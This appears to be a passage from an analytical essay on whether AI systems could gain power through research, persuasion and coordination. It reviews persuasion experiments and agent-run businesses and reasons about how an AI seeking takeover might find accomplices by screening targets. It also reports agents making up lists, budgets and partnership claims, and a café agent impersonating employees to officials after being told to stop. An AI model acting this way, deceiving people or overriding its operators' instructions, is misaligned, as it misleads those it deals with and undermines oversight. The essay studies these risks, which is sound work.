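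The important question for these sciences is whether a better reasoner would need fewer experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured this in *TasteVal* for AI research, where an experiment usually means training a model on a computer. They wrote eight new research problems and kept them unpublished so that no AI system could have seen the answers. The system under test designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI programmer, the same one in every run, carried them out. Each run had up to 40 hours of computing on one high-end chip. They also recruited 24 human experts, who worked with the same AI programmer under the same limits. At least two experts attempted each problem, and the best attempt became the standard.

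The main measure is how much computing a system needs to reach a given result. If an expert takes 40 hours to reach a score that the system reaches in 20, the system is twice as efficient. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts (95 percent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), while GPT-4, from 2023, was 0.03 times as efficient. The efficiency of the best systems has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

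So choosing experiments better does reduce the number needed, at least in this field. But the quality of the final results has risen much more slowly, doubling about every 14.6 months with no sign of speeding up. Recent systems have improved mainly by reaching good solutions faster. Jaffe and Sherburn classified 540 of the AI systems' solutions and found none with a component new to the literature. The experts' solutions had none either, so the tasks may not have given anyone much reason to invent something.

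The study also estimated how much prediction error is unavoidable. A researcher who can predict an experiment's result doesn't need to run it, so Jaffe and Sherburn asked AI systems to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from their descriptions and from earlier results. They then ran 24 experiments nine times each, changing only the random starting conditions, to see how much the scores varied by chance. On their scale, guessing that each experiment would score the same as the previous one gave an error of 0.608, while chance variation would give even a perfect predictor an error of at least 0.211. The best systems had closed about half of that gap and, if the trend continued, would close 90 percent of it around October 2030.

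More thinking can partly replace experiments too. When the researchers made an older model, Opus 5.0, keep thinking while its experiments ran, its efficiency rose by an estimated 38 percent and its total cost by 53 percent, although the result was also consistent with no gain in efficiency. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 rarely repeated a run to check whether an improvement was due to chance, whereas the strongest human researchers measured how much results varied by chance and ignored improvements smaller than that. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, as it often is in real research, Opus 5.0's efficiency fell by about half, though four problems are too few to be sure of the size of the drop.

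If a gain of 2.3 times carried over to laboratory science, projects could finish much sooner. In the earlier example, a 100-day project still took 46 days with thinking ten times faster, because 40 of those days were waiting. If better choices also cut the waiting by a factor of 2.3, the total would fall to about 23 days. But the tasks that produced this gain were unusually well suited to fast learning. Scoring a solution typically took less than ten minutes, and the researcher could watch an experiment's progress and cancel it early. Much of biology doesn't provide feedback that quickly, and its experiments also require skilled manual work.

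Some experiments take a long time because of what they measure. A trial to find out whether a drug keeps patients alive for five years takes at least five years, however good the reasoning behind the choice of drug. Researchers can shorten the trial by measuring something that changes sooner, such as tumour size. But they first need evidence that the early change predicts survival, and getting that evidence requires following patients for the full five years.

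## Persuasion: changing minds and getting people to act

James Fodor and his critic both had little evidence when they argued over whether an AI system could get people to cooperate. Researchers have since tested AI persuasion on roughly 100,000 people, and AI systems are now better than skilled humans at changing people's opinions in text conversations. How much power this gives AI systems depends on what they ask people to do.

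### What a takeover would need from people

People can change their attitudes without giving anything up. Someone who comes to favour a higher minimum wage can go on living exactly as before. A small action, such as signing a petition, takes a minute or a few pence. Persuading someone to make a serious sacrifice against their own interest is much harder, such as persuading an engineer to risk prison by copying secret files. Lasting authority gives still more influence, because people who accept it keep following instructions without hearing a new argument each time.

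To take over, an AI system would mostly need a few people to give it access, money or physical help at serious risk to themselves, and eventually many more to keep obeying it or at least not resist. Changing people's attitudes would matter mainly if the system sought power legally, for example by getting voters to support looser rules for AI. Deception could also hide the risks from the people who help. For example, a technician might assemble equipment for what seems to be an ordinary customer without knowing there is a reason to refuse.

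### From matching people to beating them

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) is an early study comparing AI and human persuaders. Participants took a quiz of ten two-option questions and were paid for correct answers. A persuader, either another participant or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, argued for the right answer on some questions and the wrong answer on others. Human persuaders earned money when the quiz taker chose the answer they argued for. Quiz takers chose the persuader's answer 67.5 percent of the time when the persuader was Claude and 59.9 percent of the time when it was a human. Another model, DeepSeek v3, was not clearly more persuasive than people overall.

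Kobi Hackenburg, a researcher at Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, has led three of the largest studies since then. The earliest, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), examined what makes AI persuasive. In it, 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 models and rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after. Telling a model to supply facts and evidence worked better than telling it to use stories or moral appeals. The best combination of model, training and instructions moved opinions by an estimated 15.9 points. The study included no human persuaders, but Hackenburg and colleagues suggested that AI could be more persuasive than even elite ones because it can produce so much information so quickly.

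*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) then tested this in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. Participants rated one of ten British policy proposals, chatted by text for about 14 minutes with an AI or a human persuader, without being told which, and rated the proposal again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. AI persuaders moved opinions by about 13 points more than the control chats did.

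| Human persuaders | Number | Preparation | Points they moved opinion | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a tournament of 1,154 laypeople | 87 | 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | Topics a week ahead | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | About 8 hours of paid research and 1.5 of practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |
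| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | About 8 more hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

All the debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics and competed for prizes of up to £1,000, plus a bonus for each conversation that depended on how they did against the AI. Even so, none of the 275 people in the lay and debating groups had an estimated effect as large as the AI average. AI also converted 48 percent of the listeners who initially opposed its position, while the groups of people converted 24 to 34 percent.

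### Volume more than insight

The coaching tool let the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They learned something from it, since they then made 54 percent more checkable claims per conversation. But their persuasiveness rose by only about one point, which is consistent with no improvement.

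Slowing the AI down and shortening its messages worked much better. The AI had far higher *throughput*, the amount of content produced per unit of time. It averaged 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues made some of the AI systems write messages of about 55 words and wait about 92 seconds before sending them, the 4.1-point lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 (95 percent confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

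The AI's lead over the debaters seems to have come from the number of claims it could make. When both had the same space and time, the AI's checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and its lead disappeared. This suggests that it did not understand better than the debaters which argument would move a particular listener. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasiveness. After adjusting for the number of claims, Hackenburg and colleagues found no clear difference between AI and people.

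The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and listeners could barely tell which partners were making things up. Persuasion of this kind therefore does not require the persuader to be right, which is what we would normally expect better reasoning to help with.

However, the number of claims may be a proxy for something else, such as a general impression that the case is strong. Listeners also found the slower AI less enjoyable and less understanding, although their ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned fell further. Finally, the AI was about as persuasive, word for word, as coached world-class debaters, which is hardly a failure of cognition, and it could also write far more than they could.

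An AI system can talk to a million people at once, but writing faster can't increase its effect on each person indefinitely, because people can only read so fast. At 294 words a reply, a conversation of six or seven replies contains around 1,900 words, which a typical adult takes about eight minutes to read. That is already more than half of a 14-minute conversation.

### From opinions to actions

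Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, tested whether AI systems could persuade people to sign real petitions on causes such as nuclear disarmament and child poverty. They ran two experiments with a total of 14,779 British adults. To sign, participants had to go to a separate website, enter a name and email address, and agree to receive emails. A conversation with a persuasive AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

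In the first experiment, the AI conversation also led participants to give about 8 pence more of their bonus to the organisation behind the petition. They could also raise money for it by clicking on a screen up to 100 times, but the conversation added an average of only 2.3 clicks. That effect was no longer statistically significant when the researchers left out one of the eight petitions. Clicking on a screen is much less burdensome than risking prison, but the result is a hint that persuasion weakens as the request becomes more burdensome.

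An AI's effect on opinions did not reliably predict its effect on signatures. The correlation between the two was 0.05 across 15 combinations of models and instructions in the first experiment and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the second, neither distinguishable from zero. Presenting facts about the issue was among the best of the eight strategies for changing opinions but the worst for getting signatures, which it raised by 16.2 points. A strategy that let the AI mix all the techniques raised signatures by 23.7 points.

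Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already agreed with it. An AI system looking for helpers might therefore do better to find sympathisers and push them to act than to convert opponents. For the same reason, the throughput finding about opinions can't be assumed to hold for actions.

In the last of their four experiments comparing AI with experts, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues tested whether persuasion could get people to donate to Save the Children. They recruited 18 canvassers from Appco UK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. After a conversation with a canvasser or an AI, each participant could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a non-political conversation, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

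The AI beat professional canvassers by a wide margin, but the canvassers had to type, which is not how they usually work. The researchers did not test a slowed-down AI in this experiment, so nobody knows whether the AI's speed explains the extra donations. Potential donors rated the AI higher on everything the researchers asked about, including empathy and helping them make a concrete plan to give.

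Most of these effects faded. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026. Among those who answered, the effect of an AI conversation on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 after a median of ten months, and the effect of a human conversation from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to detect. In the donation experiment, one conversation could produce a donation on the day, but about four and a half months later neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to give.

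### Acting against one's own interest

In AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people, or teams of them with simple tools, at forecasting or at persuading others to act against their own interest. Whether the prediction about persuasion has already failed depends on what counts as acting against one's interest.

The donation test is a poor substitute for what Narayanan and Kapoor seem to have had in mind, because many donors want to help children and are glad to have given. Still, a person who gives 30 pence to Save the Children is worse off financially. If that counts as acting against self-interest, the prediction has failed, because the AI beat trained humans by a factor of three.

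The quiz experiment comes closer, because quiz takers who believed a false argument lost money and got nothing in return. They chose the wrong answer 45.7 percent of the time when Claude argued for it, and 35.4 percent of the time when humans did. People who took the quiz alone got 70.2 percent of questions right. Deceptive humans brought this down to 62.4 percent and deceptive Claude to 55.1 percent. But those humans were ordinary online participants with no training in persuasion. The donation test did use professionals, but its conflict with self-interest was doubtful.

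Neither experiment tested teams with tools. In the contest with the debaters, the researchers disabled copying and pasting and did not let human persuaders type while they waited for a reply. These rules kept AI-written text out of the human messages, but they also prevented the debaters from using a stock of prepared answers. If the AI won mainly because of how much it wrote, three debaters who could paste from a good file of facts might have closed much of the gap.

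Google DeepMind has tested persuasion with somewhat more realistic decisions. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, ran experiments on finance, health and public policy with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Some participants talked to a model instructed to manipulate them, and everyone then faced choices, including whether to commit money. The model changed beliefs and behaviour, but using manipulative tactics more often did not reliably make it more successful. The comparison group read information cards instead of talking to a person, so the experiments can't show whether AI does better than trained people.

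Akbulut and colleagues also note that causing real harm in an experiment is indefensible, which makes the most important version of the prediction very hard to test. No ethics board will let researchers test whether an AI system can talk people out of their savings. Criminals may try it, though, and court cases and bank records of fraud could eventually be better evidence than any laboratory study. For now, the results count against Narayanan and Kapoor when people have little to lose, but there is no good comparison for high-stakes cases.

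### Getting people to listen

In all of these experiments, the researchers paid people to take part in the conversation. An AI system trying to persuade the public has to get people's attention some other way. In the petition study, the eight strategies differed little in how many signatures they got, and Hackenburg and colleagues suggested that the main bottleneck may be exposure or engagement rather than rhetoric.

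Ben Tappin, who worked on all three Hackenburg studies, argues in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* (2025) that popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content, while a very persuasive message is rarely tens of times more persuasive than an average one. For example, a message that persuades 2 percent of 1,000 readers wins over 20 people, while one that persuades 1 percent of 100,000 readers wins over 1,000.

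The best test of this outside a survey is a field experiment by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot with web search and a phone app, and recruited American voters to use it for ordinary tasks such as planning trips. After four weeks, they randomly assigned 3,160 users to different versions. For the next eight weeks, one version secretly argued against the user's view of a universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone), but only when the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. Other users had the normal chatbot, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

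Eight weeks of secret persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single open conversation moved them by 0.36. If people had been voting on a basic income of $1,500 a month, the secret persuasion would have changed the vote by about 1 percentage point and the open conversation by about 21 points.

One reason is that the subject seldom came up. After five weeks, only a third of the secret group had seen basic income mentioned. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to the app, but 40 percent of the group still never saw a mention. But this can't be the whole explanation. If the secret persuasion affected only the 60 percent who saw a mention, its effect on them was about 0.034/0.6, or 0.057 standard deviations. That is still less than a sixth of the effect of the open conversation, probably because a passing remark is much weaker than a full argument.

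A smaller test within the same project supports this. Velez and colleagues paid users to discuss social media with a chatbot secretly instructed to praise it. Users' opinions moved by 0.168 standard deviations, and more than half of the effect remained three weeks later. Secret persuasion can work when people are already discussing the relevant subject, but a chatbot that keeps raising the subject soon looks suspicious. To have a large effect on the public, a company or an AI system probably has to argue openly, which gives other people a chance to notice and respond.

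This limit applies less to a takeover that needs only a few helpers. The chatbot in the field experiment had to persuade whoever signed up, whereas a system looking for accomplices could choose its targets. It might already have their attention if they use it at work every day.

### Rivals, warnings and trust

People in these experiments heard from only one persuader. A voter hears from several campaigns, and an employee whom an AI system tried to recruit could talk to colleagues, a spouse or the police. Other AI systems could argue the opposite case with the same number of claims, and the opposing effects might largely cancel out. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues point out that equal access to the models would not make everyone equally powerful, because the companies that build them could decide which positions the models will argue for.

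Participants also had little reason to be on guard, though Liu and colleagues did tell quiz takers that their partner might be an AI and might not be helpful. Many became more careful as the quiz went on. Claude's lead over the human persuaders started at about 13 percentage points and shrank by about one point with each question. The decline came from questions where Claude argued for the wrong answer. After clearly seeing through one false argument, quiz takers went along with Claude 60.5 percent of the time, down from 72.6 percent.

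Learning this lesson seems to depend on finding out that the advice was wrong. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested AI advisers that were always right, always wrong or right half the time. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the adviser that was always right 67 percent of the time and the one that was always wrong 21 percent of the time. When they did not see the answers, the adviser that was always wrong persuaded them 48 percent of the time, no less often than the one that was always right.

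This is worrying for decisions whose results take years to appear. An official who follows an AI system's advice on how to supervise AI systems may not learn that the advice was bad until it is too late to change course. People also start out trusting AI advisers. In one of these experiments, participants followed AI advisers 83 percent of the time and human advisers 65 percent of the time, and a good record helped AI advisers more than human ones.

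In the first experiment, AI advisers that had given correct advice four times in a row could then persuade students of something false. This resembles, on a tiny scale, Bostrom's scenario of a system that behaves well until it no longer needs to. But only 24 students were in that position, and all they could lose was a correct answer to a reasoning puzzle. They are very different from a guard who knows the consequences of releasing a dangerous system, and the AI-box games did not test such a guard either.

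### How much stronger persuasion could become

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as expecting AI to reach "superhuman persuasion" well before it is superhuman in general. It also quotes Yudkowsky's suggestion that a superintelligence could exploit the human brain in ways we don't understand. Altman's prediction has come true, at least for political opinions and small donations, if "superhuman" means better than expert humans in a text conversation. No experiment has come close to showing superhuman persuasion in the stronger sense of being able to make nearly anyone do nearly anything.

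AI systems may be more persuasive once people trust them than they are as strangers in a 14-minute chat. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) argues that companions, chatbots that act as friends or partners, could be more persuasive than ordinary chatbots because they know intimate details and their users become attached to them. Users interviewed for *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) described companions that kept trying to deepen the relationship. One said her companion's farewell conversation made her wonder whether to delete the app at all.

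These are stories from a few users, and *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) notes that there are no rigorous long-term studies of AI companionship. The eight-week field experiment comes closest, and its weekly surveys showed no clear sign that persuasion built up over time. But its chatbot was a useful assistant that occasionally mentioned basic income, so users had no reason to love it.

Personal data could also make AI systems more persuasive, but its effect has been small so far. In *The levers of political persuasion*, Hackenburg and colleagues found that tailoring arguments to the listener added about 0.4 points. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) tested charity appeals tailored to the reader's age, sex, politics and religion. Tailoring helped in one experiment, but in the other the only clear effect was that appeals written for the wrong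 kind of person did worse. In both, readers were dividing a bonus of just 10 cents. None of these systems had the kind of information that years of private conversations would contain, such as a secret debt or a grudge against an employer.

There are also reasons to expect a ceiling on AI persuasion. People can read only so much, and most of what they absorb fades within months. Persuasiveness rises slowly as models become more powerful. *The levers of political persuasion* estimates that training a model with ten times as much computing adds about 1.6 points to a typical effect of 10.6. At that rate, doubling the effect would take nearly five million times as much computing. Changes in training methods can do more, since two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart in persuasive effect. Hackenburg and colleagues also mention psychological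 theories that people are hard to persuade past a certain point because they evolved to be wary of being misled.

The AI systems in the 2026 contests moved opinions by about 13 points, less than the 15.9 that the 2025 study estimated for the best combination of methods. The topics were different, so this is only weak evidence that AI persuasiveness is levelling off. The contests also ended in May 2026, before the release of that year's strongest models.

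A ceiling on the average effect of persuasion would not protect against a system that needs only a handful of accomplices and can approach millions of people. However, some of those people would report it, which could stop it. Suppose one person in 10,000 would agree to commit a serious crime for an AI system, and one in 1,000 would report the request. If the system asks people at random, one at a time, its chance of finding an accomplice before anyone reports it is only 1 in 11.

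But the system might first get to know people through harmless conversation and ask only the most promising ones. If one in 1,000 of those would agree and only one in 10,000 would report it, the chance that someone agrees before anyone reports it rises to 10 in 11. Knowing more about individuals has done little to help AI change average opinions, but it could greatly help a system choose whom to ask.

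## Coordination: getting copies and people to work to one plan

A single accomplice can copy a file or open a door, but a larger plan needs many workers doing different things at the right times, often for months. An AI system could give that work to copies of itself, people, or both. So far, AI systems have been much better at coordinating copies than people, at least when a computer can check the work.

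### What copies gain and lose

Copies of one model share their training, exchange messages within seconds and need no sleep or wages. But they need computing power, which can cost more than their work brings in. A reporter who visited Luna's shop in September 2026 found its revenue "lagging far behind" the cost of running the AI, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

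Copies also have trouble sharing what they learn. A model can work with only a limited amount of text at a time (its *context window*), so a copy that has spent a day on a problem has to summarise its work for the others, who don't see what the summary leaves out. Copies that don't know what the others are doing may do the same job twice. Keeping everyone informed gets harder as a team grows, since 10 workers form 45 pairs and 100 workers form 4,950. Companies deal with this through managers and departments. Andon Labs organises its AI-run businesses similarly, with a lead agent above others that handle purchasing, customer messages and logistics (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*).

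A single agent that can't see its earlier actions has much the same problem as a copy that was never told about them. Mona, the agent that runs the Stockholm café, ordered 6,000 napkins and 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of employees. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs suspects Mona "completely forgets" an old order once it drops out of the context window.

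Another drawback of shared training is that copies tend to make the same mistakes. If each reviewer misses one error in ten, three reviewers whose misses are independent would together miss only one error in 1,000, but three who miss the same errors would still miss one in ten.

In Anthropic's Project Vend, a version of Claude named Claudius ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. Claudius gave away too much, so the experimenters put another agent above it as chief executive. Discounts fell by about 80 percent and giveaways by half. But the chief executive approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled refunds and doubled store credit. On some nights the two agents exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" until morning. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) points out that both agents ran on the same model and had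 many of the same weaknesses, and says the shop may have become profitable in spite of its chief executive. Adding an agent that only designed T-shirts and other merchandise worked better, which Anthropic attributes partly to the clear division of roles.

Agents built on different models can mislead each other too. The AI Village is a public experiment in which models from several companies share a group chat and work on open-ended goals. While the agents were planning an event in 2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a mailing list of 93 people and told another agent to look it up. All four agents on the project spent four days trying to recover the list, although several people told them it had never existed. AI Village's *The Story of the World's First AI-Organized Event* says the other agents tended to believe what o3 made up and write it into their own memories.

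Sharing information sometimes helped. In a contest to win as many computer games as possible, agents announced which games they were beating, and the agents that copied those choices scored higher than they would have alone. But when the organisers gave a few of the Village's goals to a single agent, it typically did about as well as the whole group, according to Tekofsky, in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*

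### Work that divides well

Agent teams have done far better in mathematics. In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem (no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2). According to Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (November 2026), dozens of agents working under one researcher wrote the proof in 11 days. In October the company Axiom Math announced a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose human proof is about 15,000 pages long. Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that dozens of agents, directed by its staff, finished the work in 24 days and found errors, mostly minor, in the published arguments.

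A long proof can be split into thousands of smaller statements, called lemmas, and a program can check the proof of each one separately. Suppose a project has 1,000 lemmas and an agent proves each one correctly half the time. If the program rejects every bad proof, the agent needs about 2,000 attempts to complete the whole proof. Without the program, about 500 of the 1,000 lemmas would have wrong proofs, and nobody would know which.

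The checker also removes most of the disadvantages of using copies. An agent can rely on a lemma without reading its proof or trusting the agent that wrote it, so it needs very little context from that agent. A blind spot that all the copies share can waste time, but the checker will still reject any false proof that results. The main remaining danger is a badly written definition or theorem, because the checker would then accept a proof of the wrong thing.

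Teams can divide software work in a similar way. A team translating an old program into a new language can run both versions and compare the results, which probably helped with the 500,000-line translation that Genewein and colleagues mention.

These successes are limited evidence about coordination. Mathematicians had already proved both theorems on paper, so the agents did not have to invent the overall plan, and people directed both projects. A takeover plan would also have no checker, because an agent can't run a program to find out whether a supplier will deliver or a recruit will keep quiet. Each failed attempt might also alert someone.

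### Raising money and filling a park

The AI Village shows how well AI agents perform when success depends on people. Each agent gets its own computer, internet access and email. In 2025 the organisers gave 19 models a series of 16 goals, and at first people could join the group chat and help. Some results appear below, along with the charity drive that the organisers repeated in 2026.

| Goal | Could people join the chat? | Result |
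|---|---|---|
| Raise money for charity, 2025 | Yes | About $2,000 |
| Hold an event for 100 people, 2025 | Yes | 23 came |
| Sell their own merchandise, 2025 | For the first half | About $200 in sales |
| Run an experiment on people, 2025 | No | 39 participants, but no control group |
| Build a blog audience, 2025 | No | 98 subscribers for the best blog |
| Raise money for charity, 2026 | No | $510 |

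The agents of 2026 were more capable than those of 2025 and produced several websites, a promotional video and a quiz, but they raised only about a quarter as much money. Most of the 2025 donations came from people watching the agents, and Tekofsky (2026), in *More capable AI, less money raised*, thinks the main reason for the drop is that fewer people watched in 2026. The chat was closed to viewers, so they could no longer talk to the agents or help them. An AI-run fundraiser was also less of a novelty by 2026, when many people were using agents at work.

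The agents made matters worse by advertising mostly to other AI agents. They had just spent a week on websites where agents talk to each other, and they kept posting there. On one blogging site for agents, Claude Opus wrote 187,270 of the 187,460 comments. Better reasoning should have fixed this, since agents on a message board rarely have money to give, but it could not have restored the novelty of an AI fundraiser.

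Tekofsky rejects the conclusion that the older models were better fundraisers. The organisers aimed for a similar number of running hours, but the models, the rules of the chat, the agents' recent experience and the public's interest all changed between the two drives. We can't tell from two fundraisers how much the newer models' greater capability helped, but it didn't make up for losing the audience.

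The event in the park had several kinds of problems. Four agents set out to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people. o3 took charge of finding a venue, made up a budget, and in 26 days sent one email to a venue. Claude Sonnet 3.7 negotiated with another venue before learning that it would cost $7,500, which the agents didn't have. A public library didn't reply, and the agents had no way to phone it. They also struggled to open online accounts, because many sites require a phone number or use picture puzzles to keep bots out.

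On day 20 the organisers told the agents to stop looking for a venue and choose a park. The organisers also provided someone to livestream the event. A woman who saw Sonnet's request on Twitter volunteered to host, and on 18 June 2025 she read the agents' story aloud to 23 people in Dolores Park.

Most of the wasted time came from poor reasoning, especially o3 making things up, and later models did better. Tekofsky reports that GPT-5.2 had not made up a phone or a budget as o3 did. Better reasoning would have helped less where the agents needed access to a phone or accounts. The volunteer host did what the agents could not have done themselves, and she came forward because the project interested her.

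The more capable agents were still not trustworthy. Late in 2025, Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails to promote a poverty website and a game. Most of the emails contained made-up claims, such as that a charity had become a partner. Only a few dozen arrived, because many of the addresses did not exist. The organisers then told the agents not to contact strangers unasked. False claims can lose an agent the cooperation it is seeking, because someone who catches it inventing a partner is unlikely to answer its next email.

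### Customers who push back

People in the Village mostly wanted the agents to succeed, but the customers in Project Vend were Anthropic employees, many of whom enjoyed outwitting an AI. For about a month in spring 2025, the AI agent Claudius, then running on Claude Sonnet 3.7, chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers, while people from Andon Labs filled the shelves.

The shop lost money. Claudius did not act on an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, and it sold tungsten cubes for less than they cost. Someone pointed out that a 25 percent employee discount made no sense when 99 percent of customers were employees. Claudius agreed and announced an end to discount codes, but was offering them again within days. Anthropic speculated that Claude's training as a helpful assistant made it too willing to please, and thought that better tools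 and instructions would help.

In the second phase, newer models had software for tracking customers and could always see what each item had cost. They also had to research the price and delivery time before making an offer. The shop mostly stopped having weeks with losses, and it expanded to New York and London. Since the models, tools and instructions all changed, nobody can say how much of the gain came from better reasoning. Anthropic says the required procedures were among the most effective changes. It also says the staff had begun to tire of pressing for discounts.

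Claudius remained easy to fool. One employee claimed without evidence that a whole part of the company had voted to name the chief executive agent "Big Dawg", and Claudius ended up announcing that a human employee named Mihir had been elected to run the business. Both Claudius and its chief executive were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for the following January, until someone told them about a 1958 US law banning onion futures. Claudius also offered an employee $10 an hour to guard the shop, though this was below California's minimum wage and Claudius had no authority to hire anyone.

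A better reasoner would have asked for evidence of the vote and looked up the law. It would also have known that it couldn't hire a guard, but would still have been unable to. *Wall Street Journal* reporters had even more success than the Anthropic staff. They manipulated the agent running a machine in their newsroom into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot.

Andon Labs describes the vending business much more favourably. Lukas Petersson, one of its founders, told Fortune in June 2026, "I don't actually think humans can do much better." In September the company said that by the end of 2025 the best models could run a vending machine at a profit (technews, 2026, *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由*, a Japanese summary of the announcement). Both claims come from a company that was about to offer outsiders its software for running businesses, but they are plausible for a machine with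 a limited range of goods and friendly customers.

A small test by Fortune's staff went less smoothly. About 25 journalists asked an Andon Labs agent called Vendo to buy supplies for a conference. It turned down requests for firearms and recognized a forged letter from the hotel as fake. But it lost track of several orders, recorded items as bought when they weren't, and ordered everything the night before the event. The supplies arrived just in time. Petersson told Lichtenberg that the agent is very good with a single task but gets overwhelmed by a hundred at once.

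Vendo's main limitation was attention, and running copies of it might have helped. With one copy per order, each copy would have had only one task to remember, but another agent would still have had to track the total budget and make sure that two copies didn't buy the same thing.

### Employees and officials

Luna and Mona have to deal with employees and government offices as well as customers. Luna advertised jobs on Indeed and interviewed applicants by video call, but didn't tell them at the start that their only boss would be an AI. It then forgot to schedule anyone for the shop's opening day and got one employee to come in at the last minute, SFist reports. A calendar with reminders would probably have prevented this, so the mistake is weak evidence of how hard it is to manage people.

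The shop's legal dependence on Andon Labs as tenant and employer was harder to fix. Lukas Petersson said Luna sometimes struggled with permits. Good reasoning might have got Luna through the forms, but a landlord and an employee still want a person or company they can hold legally responsible.

Luna was also slow to dismiss the employee who kept arriving late. It issued warnings and arranged extra training for months before Andon Labs reminded it of its own attendance policy. Even then, Stan reports, Luna only recommended dismissal, and people at the company reviewed the decision and carried it out. Lukas Petersson thinks a human boss would probably have acted much sooner. Because people reviewed the dismissal, his claim to Fortune two months earlier that the businesses had no human "decision-makers" is too strong for this case.

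The staff also correct Luna's instructions. A clerk quoted by Slashdot said it was "almost like I'm running the store", with an AI that has a checklist. He sometimes ignores Luna's requests to check something in the back room because going there would leave the shop floor empty. Luna has repeatedly mistaken a built-in electrical cover for a loose coaster and asked him to remove it. He still calls Luna a decent manager and likes its flexibility about time off. Luna's plans work partly because the clerk wants the shop to run well and knows when to ignore its instructions. A system trying to get people to do something they opposed could not rely on them to fix its mistakes.

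Mona handled the café's paperwork surprisingly well. It arranged electricity and internet service, got a permit for outdoor seating, and opened accounts with wholesalers. It was worse at daily operations. Some days it ordered too much bread, and other days it ordered too late and the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. According to the Andon Labs post that Willison (2026) quotes, it bought 120 eggs for a café with no stove, then suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven until the staff explained that they would probably explode. A better reasoner would have checked what equipment the kitchen had.

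Mona's dealings with the alcohol licensing office are more worrying. Mona wrote to officials under the name of an Andon Labs employee because it expected them to answer a human faster. After the company told it to stop, it used another employee's name, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*. Mona may well have been right that officials would answer a human faster, but it tried to make up for its lack of standing by deceiving them. Better reasoning might have led it to foresee the trouble this would cause, or might just have made the deception harder to notice.

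Neither business was making money by the autumn. Luna had predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. By September the shop had about $60,000 left of its $100,000. The café took in $5,700 in roughly its first month and spent more than $16,000 of its $21,000 budget, much of it on setting up. Tuutti's report in November found that it was still losing money. Andon Labs blames high rent and wages, says both businesses have improved as the models have, and expects them to become profitable eventually.

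Better reasoning would probably improve the choice of stock. A reporter who visited the shop on a sunny afternoon found little worth buying and nobody else there. But even good stock sells only if passers-by notice it, and some people come in to see the AI rather than to shop. An hour into one shift, two customers had come in, and both had taken free pins and stickers and bought nothing.

An AI system that takes over an existing business avoids some of these problems because earlier owners have already found customers and suppliers. Stanciuc (2026), in *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired*, reports that monthly revenue rose by 127.7 percent at one of the three businesses run by Skyfall AI's agent, while revenue at another was still 3 percent below its level at the time of purchase. Higher revenue doesn't necessarily mean higher profit, and with only three businesses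 and no comparison group, we can't tell how much the agent contributed.

### Small forces with local allies

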